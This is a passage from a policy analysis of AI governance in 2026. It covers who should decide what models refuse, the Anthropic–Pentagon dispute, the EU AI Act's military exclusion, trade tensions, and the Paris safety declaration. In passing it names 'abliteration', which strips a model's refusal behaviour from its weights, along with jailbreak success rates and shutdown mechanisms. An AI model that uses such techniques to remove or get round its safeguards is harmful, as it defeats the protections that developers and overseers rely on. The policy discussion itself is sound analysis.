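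Responsibility is harder to assign when another company causes the leak. Suppose a defence contractor receives the government version, builds it into a chemistry assistant and sells the assistant in Germany. The contractor has hardly retrained the model, so it doesn't become a provider under the one-third test. The developer never offered this version in Europe and may not know it is there.

The guidelines' rule on excluded markets could close the gap. If the developer's contract clearly limited the version to US government use, the Commission could treat the contractor as the provider, because the contractor brought the version to the EU. The contractor would argue that the developer already sells the same model in Europe, and that the guidelines count all of a provider's versions as one model. The developer can strengthen its position by stating in the contract that nobody may supply the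 government version in the EU, alone or as part of another product.

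## Who should decide what a model refuses

A developer can usually satisfy both sets of rules by selling different versions of its model, but someone still has to choose what each version refuses. The choice could fall to the elected government, the legislature or the developer.

### The case for the government

Pete Hegseth and the White House hold that officials who answer to voters should decide whether to go ahead with a lawful use of a model. They make this argument about the military, but it is arguably more persuasive in civilian government, where hundreds of offices can end up using the same general-purpose model. If a company's model handled half the paperwork for US immigration cases, and the company had trained it not to help with deportations, the company would be slowing down a policy that voters had chosen. People who sympathise with that company might object to another company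 whose model refused to help enforce gun laws.

Tsvetelina van Benthem, an Oxford lecturer in international law, says in *Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute Reverberates in European Capitals* (Ball, 2026) that "any lawful use" is much harder to define than to promise. Treaties and customary international law bind the United States in war, but there is little agreement on what counts as an autonomous weapon or as meaningful human involvement in a strike. It is unclear, for example, whether a contractor ticking a box for each target would count as meaningful involvement. Van Benthem also sees almost nowhere to challenge the Pentagon if it interpreted the law too generously.

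In wartime, a government that is allowed to do anything lawful also largely decides what is lawful. This is much less of a problem for deportation papers, because the people affected can usually go to court.

### The case for the developer

Dario Amodei defended Anthropic's right to refuse partly by arguing that its models were not reliable enough for some uses. Officials can check that kind of claim. If a company's tests show that its model picks the wrong building in two strikes out of 100, the military can repeat the tests. But testing can't settle a moral disagreement between the company and the government, such as one over surveillance.

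Van Benthem adds a legal reason for letting developers refuse. Even if a company is not liable for a particular strike, it could be liable for developing a system that cannot comply with the laws of war. Ball points out that an AI company could face civil and criminal cases in courts around the world without a superpower's legal and political protection, and that the US government could only partly indemnify it. A developer might therefore be held legally responsible for the results even if it left every decision to the Pentagon.

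However, companies can drop their own limits, and the Heinrich Böll Foundation complains that they maintain protections "only as long as convenient". Customers and employees can press a company to keep its limits. After OpenAI announced its Pentagon deal, people reportedly uninstalled ChatGPT at almost four times the previous rate, and the company's most senior hardware executive, Caitlin Kalinowski, resigned. But OpenAI kept the contract. Such pressure also depends on which issues make the news, so it would probably do little to protect a filter that nobody outside the company knows about.

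### The case for the legislature

The Next Web's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the Pentagon* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that the law should constrain powerful technologies, because a company's good intentions are not enough. The public could read a statute, and developers would no longer have to choose between losing a contract and dropping a limit. Since elected representatives would have passed the limit, the government could hardly complain that an unelected company held a veto.

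The main objection is that legislatures often don't act. Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) describes the whole field as gridlocked, and the US federal bills that might break the gridlock have not passed.

A statute would also leave many decisions to the developer. Suppose Congress banned agencies from using AI to profile Americans without a warrant, and an analyst then asked a model which phones had been at all five addresses on a list last month. The addresses could be burgled warehouses or the homes of protest organisers. Congress will not write training examples for every such request, so the developer would have to interpret the ban to decide whether the model answers, asks for a warrant number or refuses. An agency that disagreed with that interpretation would have much the same argument with the developer as before the ban.

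Still, a statute would narrow the disagreement, and a court could settle it by reading the text. Legislation seems best for a few grave uses, such as autonomous killing and mass surveillance. It is less suitable for everyday decisions, such as whether a model should answer a military doctor's questions about nerve agents, because it would be too slow and too crude.

### The same question in Europe

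The EU's AI Act would not settle a European version of the Anthropic dispute, because it excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes. If the French army told Mistral to drop a limit on autonomous weapons, the two sides would have to rely on their contract and French law. The Heinrich Böll Foundation calls the exclusion a political decision that has not had serious democratic scrutiny since AI became part of warfare, and wants the EU to review it.

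This criticism is fairer when aimed at national governments than at the EU. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, so the Commission and Parliament could not simply remove the exclusion and regulate armies. National parliaments, however, could pass their own limits on military AI.

European scholars reacted strongly to the dispute. Goutbeek, of the European Policy Centre in Brussels, called the blacklisting a dangerous precedent for European security and urged Europe to respond. Ingvild Bode, who directs the Center for War Studies at the University of Southern Denmark, told Ball that governments have to discuss civilian and military AI together "because it's the same companies". She warned that the Geneva Protocols assume, but never state, that a human is accountable for lethal decisions. Elke Schwarz of Queen Mary University of London worries that the United States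 is setting the norms for military AI "at an extremely low level", with no robust European defence rules to compete with them.

European governments said very little about the Pentagon's dealings with its suppliers. The Heinrich Böll Foundation attributes this partly to their dependence on the United States for defence, at a time when Trump had threatened to leave NATO.

Marc De Vos, a law professor at Ghent University, drew the more practical lesson that governments outside the United States need to control their own technology. He had a strong example from June, when the Trump administration, citing an unspecified national-security concern, barred all non-Americans from Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. ICTbusiness' *G7 Summit Brought US-EU AI Cooperation into Focus* reports that Anthropic would have had to verify every user's nationality to comply, so it shut both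 models down for everyone.

A hospital in Lyon could have followed every European rule and still lost access to its model overnight. Zach Meyers of CERRE, a Brussels think tank, said the episode showed that Europe and Canada could find themselves in "an extremely vulnerable position" (Chan, 2026, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*). European officials were more willing to talk about access than they had been about the Pentagon. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, told the G7 that both sides had an interest in ensuring that "our citizens and companies can safely use the best AI models". Earlier that month, the Commission had published plans to strengthen European AI companies.

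### Do EU rules burden American companies and help China?

American critics of the AI Act worry more about its cost. In *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, Nagrath (2026) argues that the Act falls mainly on US companies and so helps their Chinese rivals. Of the 12 developers that have probably trained a model above the 10^25 threshold, seven are American and one is European. American chatbots receive more than 95% of European chatbot traffic, and Chinese ones receive 0.03%.

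Nagrath also objects to fines based on worldwide turnover. Microsoft had revenue of $281.7 billion in fiscal year 2025, while its projected annual revenue from AI was $13 billion. The maximum fine for violating the general-purpose model rules, 3% of turnover, would be about $8.5 billion, or roughly two-thirds of that AI revenue. The maximum for banned practices, 7%, would be $19.7 billion, which exceeds the AI revenue entirely.

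These figures show that American companies have the most to lose, but Nagrath doesn't estimate what any developer spends on complying with the Act. The maximum fine is a poor guide to what a company that tries to comply will pay. The best-known cost estimates are for the EU's platform laws. Ball cites Meta's claim that complying with the Digital Markets Act took 590,000 engineer hours, or about 300 engineers working for a year. Compliance costs for large AI developers could be much lower, because they were already testing their models and publishing safety plans.

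The argument about China is weaker still. Chinese companies bear little of the Act's cost because they have few European customers. If DeepSeek took a large share of the market from OpenAI and its models were capable enough, it would take on the same duties. Nagrath replies in effect that Chinese companies can meanwhile spend the money they save on winning customers in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia. That is possible, but without a figure for the savings it is hard to know whether they matter.

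The argument would be stronger if it were about enforcement. The Commission can fine Microsoft fairly easily, because Microsoft has offices and customers all over Europe. It would have more trouble collecting a fine from a Chinese laboratory with no European staff, and it cannot recall weights that Europeans have already downloaded. If the Commission applied its rules strictly to cooperative companies and did not enforce them against the rest, American developers would have a legitimate complaint.

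Supporters of the rules reply that shared duties keep developers from weakening safeguards to compete. Suppose two developers could each spend two months making their filters harder to bypass. If only one does so, its rival releases first and may take its customers. Both might therefore skip the work, even if they would prefer to do it. A rule that applies to both removes the advantage of skipping it. The Commission has warned that competition is already leading developers to release powerful models without enough safety testing, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Uuk.

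This reply is convincing for models on the European market, where the rule covers every competitor. It doesn't work for military contracts, which the Act excludes. Schwarz fears a race to the bottom there as governments buy models to avoid falling behind. The Next Web argues that the Pentagon misused its purchasing power in its treatment of Anthropic, and that Europe should not mistake this for a competitive advantage gained through deregulation.

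### Trade pressure from Washington

The Trump administration has threatened tariffs over European digital rules, so far mainly platform law. After the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act in July 2026, Trump called the penalties illegal and "highly discriminatory". *Can Congress Narrow the Transatlantic Tech Divide?* (Echikson and Bologa, 2026) reports that he spoke of an investigation under Section 301, a US trade law that allows tariffs in response to unfair foreign practices.

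A fine on OpenAI or Anthropic under the AI Act would probably provoke the same complaint as the Google case, that Europe had invented a problem to harm American business. The Commission would have a better answer this time, because California and the Federal Trade Commission are also looking into the companies' safety incidents. But the US could impose tariffs anyway, and officials who expect them might settle for a promise of better safeguards instead of a fine.

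The US has also applied pressure through Pax Silica, an alliance it leads that began as an agreement on AI supply chains. The administration wanted members to endorse a broader economic-security pact on 15 November. According to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026), EU countries objected to vague definitions and to risks to their freedom to regulate. They also disagreed with the US about the term "superintelligence", which Trump has ordered federal agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence". The wording could matter in a treaty because European law defines duties in terms of AI systems and models.

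### Attempts at an international agreement

France tried to use its 2026 presidency of the G7 to bring the two sides together, but the US was reluctant from the start. *US refuses to budge on environmental impact of tech* (Herrero, 2026) reports that, according to French officials, the US was unwilling in May to discuss regulating "industry players". The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined the leaders for a working session at the Evian summit in June, the first time that AI company chiefs had done so, according to the G7 Research Group.

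In September and October, Anne Le Hénanff, France's digital minister, asked her counterparts to set up a high-level working group to assess the safety of the most advanced models and share information about incidents. The United States refused, and a White House official said the proposal would create "unnecessary bureaucracy" (Κουνέλη, 2026, *Μπλόκο των ΗΠΑ στη γαλλική πρωτοβουλία για την ασφάλεια της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, drawing on Politico's reporting). Le Hénanff said the Americans had asked the others to wait for the results of their own evaluation. She proposed resuming talks in December.

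The United Nations has not produced a binding agreement on AI. At the General Assembly in September, 20 countries called for stronger oversight, while the United States rejected regulation (The Canadian Press, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026).

France then organised an agreement without the US government. On 9 November, the leaders of nine countries, including France, Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom, signed a declaration with nine companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) commits them to develop a common framework for testing frontier models, publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and share warnings about serious incidents. They must also comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, so public authorities rather than companies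 decide the minimum standard.

Developers acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", a technique that finds the internal pattern behind a model's refusals and removes it from the weights. They also promise ways to shut down models they control, including during training and internal use.

That promise is in tension with Trump's June memorandum, which aims to stop vendors from disabling systems that US forces depend on. A company can probably comply with both, because it may not control a model on a classified military network, and having a shutdown mechanism doesn't oblige it to use one without the government's consent. But the declaration does not mention military use, so a developer can't rely on it if the Pentagon asks for fewer refusals.

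The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the Paris talks, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the declaration contains no shared risk limits and that CeSIA, a French safety group, thinks it is too weak. A company could therefore publish a test showing that its filter fails one time in ten without breaking any limit in the declaration.

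The US midterm elections have given European officials some hope. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, helped by concern about AI and data centres, and the EU has since renewed its push for a global agreement. Von der Leyen sees a chance to work with Congress but expects it to take time. Henna Virkkunen is pursuing the issue through the G7, the UN and the G20. The Brussels Times' *European Parliament calls for renewed US ties after election ‘rebuke to Trump’* (2026) reports that Brando Benifei, chair of the European Parliament's delegation for relations with the US, also wants to revive cooperation with Congress.

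The hope may be premature. Echikson and Bologa quote Javier Carbonell, an analyst at the European Policy Centre, who points out that Trump keeps his veto and extensive powers over foreign policy. Congress could enact safety rules like Europe's only if he signed them or enough Republicans voted to override his veto, and it cannot make him join an international body.

The G20 may be a more promising place for small steps. Finance ministers may agree that a model should not help anyone hack a bank, even if they disagree about political bias in chatbots. Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board, wrote to G20 finance ministers in August about AI's risks to the financial system. He urged regulators to prioritize the safe release of advanced models, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability*. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA*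 (2026) reports that Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027.

Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, was discussing a safety organisation with other governments by September, and on 3 December he said that one was needed very quickly (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*). In the November open letter, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain ask the EU to support the board.

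Canada has not publicly settled the board's powers. The name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators but cannot fine banks. A similar board for AI could agree on how to measure whether a safeguard is "sufficiently robust", and perhaps on how often a jailbreak may succeed, while the AI Office and other national or regional authorities enforced those standards. That would fill a gap in the EU's Code of Practice and partly address the complaint about cost, because a developer could run one set of tests for every member country.

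Such a board would need the countries that host the leading developers. An analyst at the European Council on Foreign Relations told Fortune (2026) that the United States and China leave "not much space" for the other G7 economies to lead. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Irish member Michael McNamara said in a parliamentary debate in October that Europe had to start talking to people it disagrees with, including China. However, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff, 2026) found that China wants to build alternative institutions for governing AI. If neither country joined, the board could still bind companies that sell to its members, much as the AI Act does, but it would have no authority over the versions those companies supply to the American or Chinese military.
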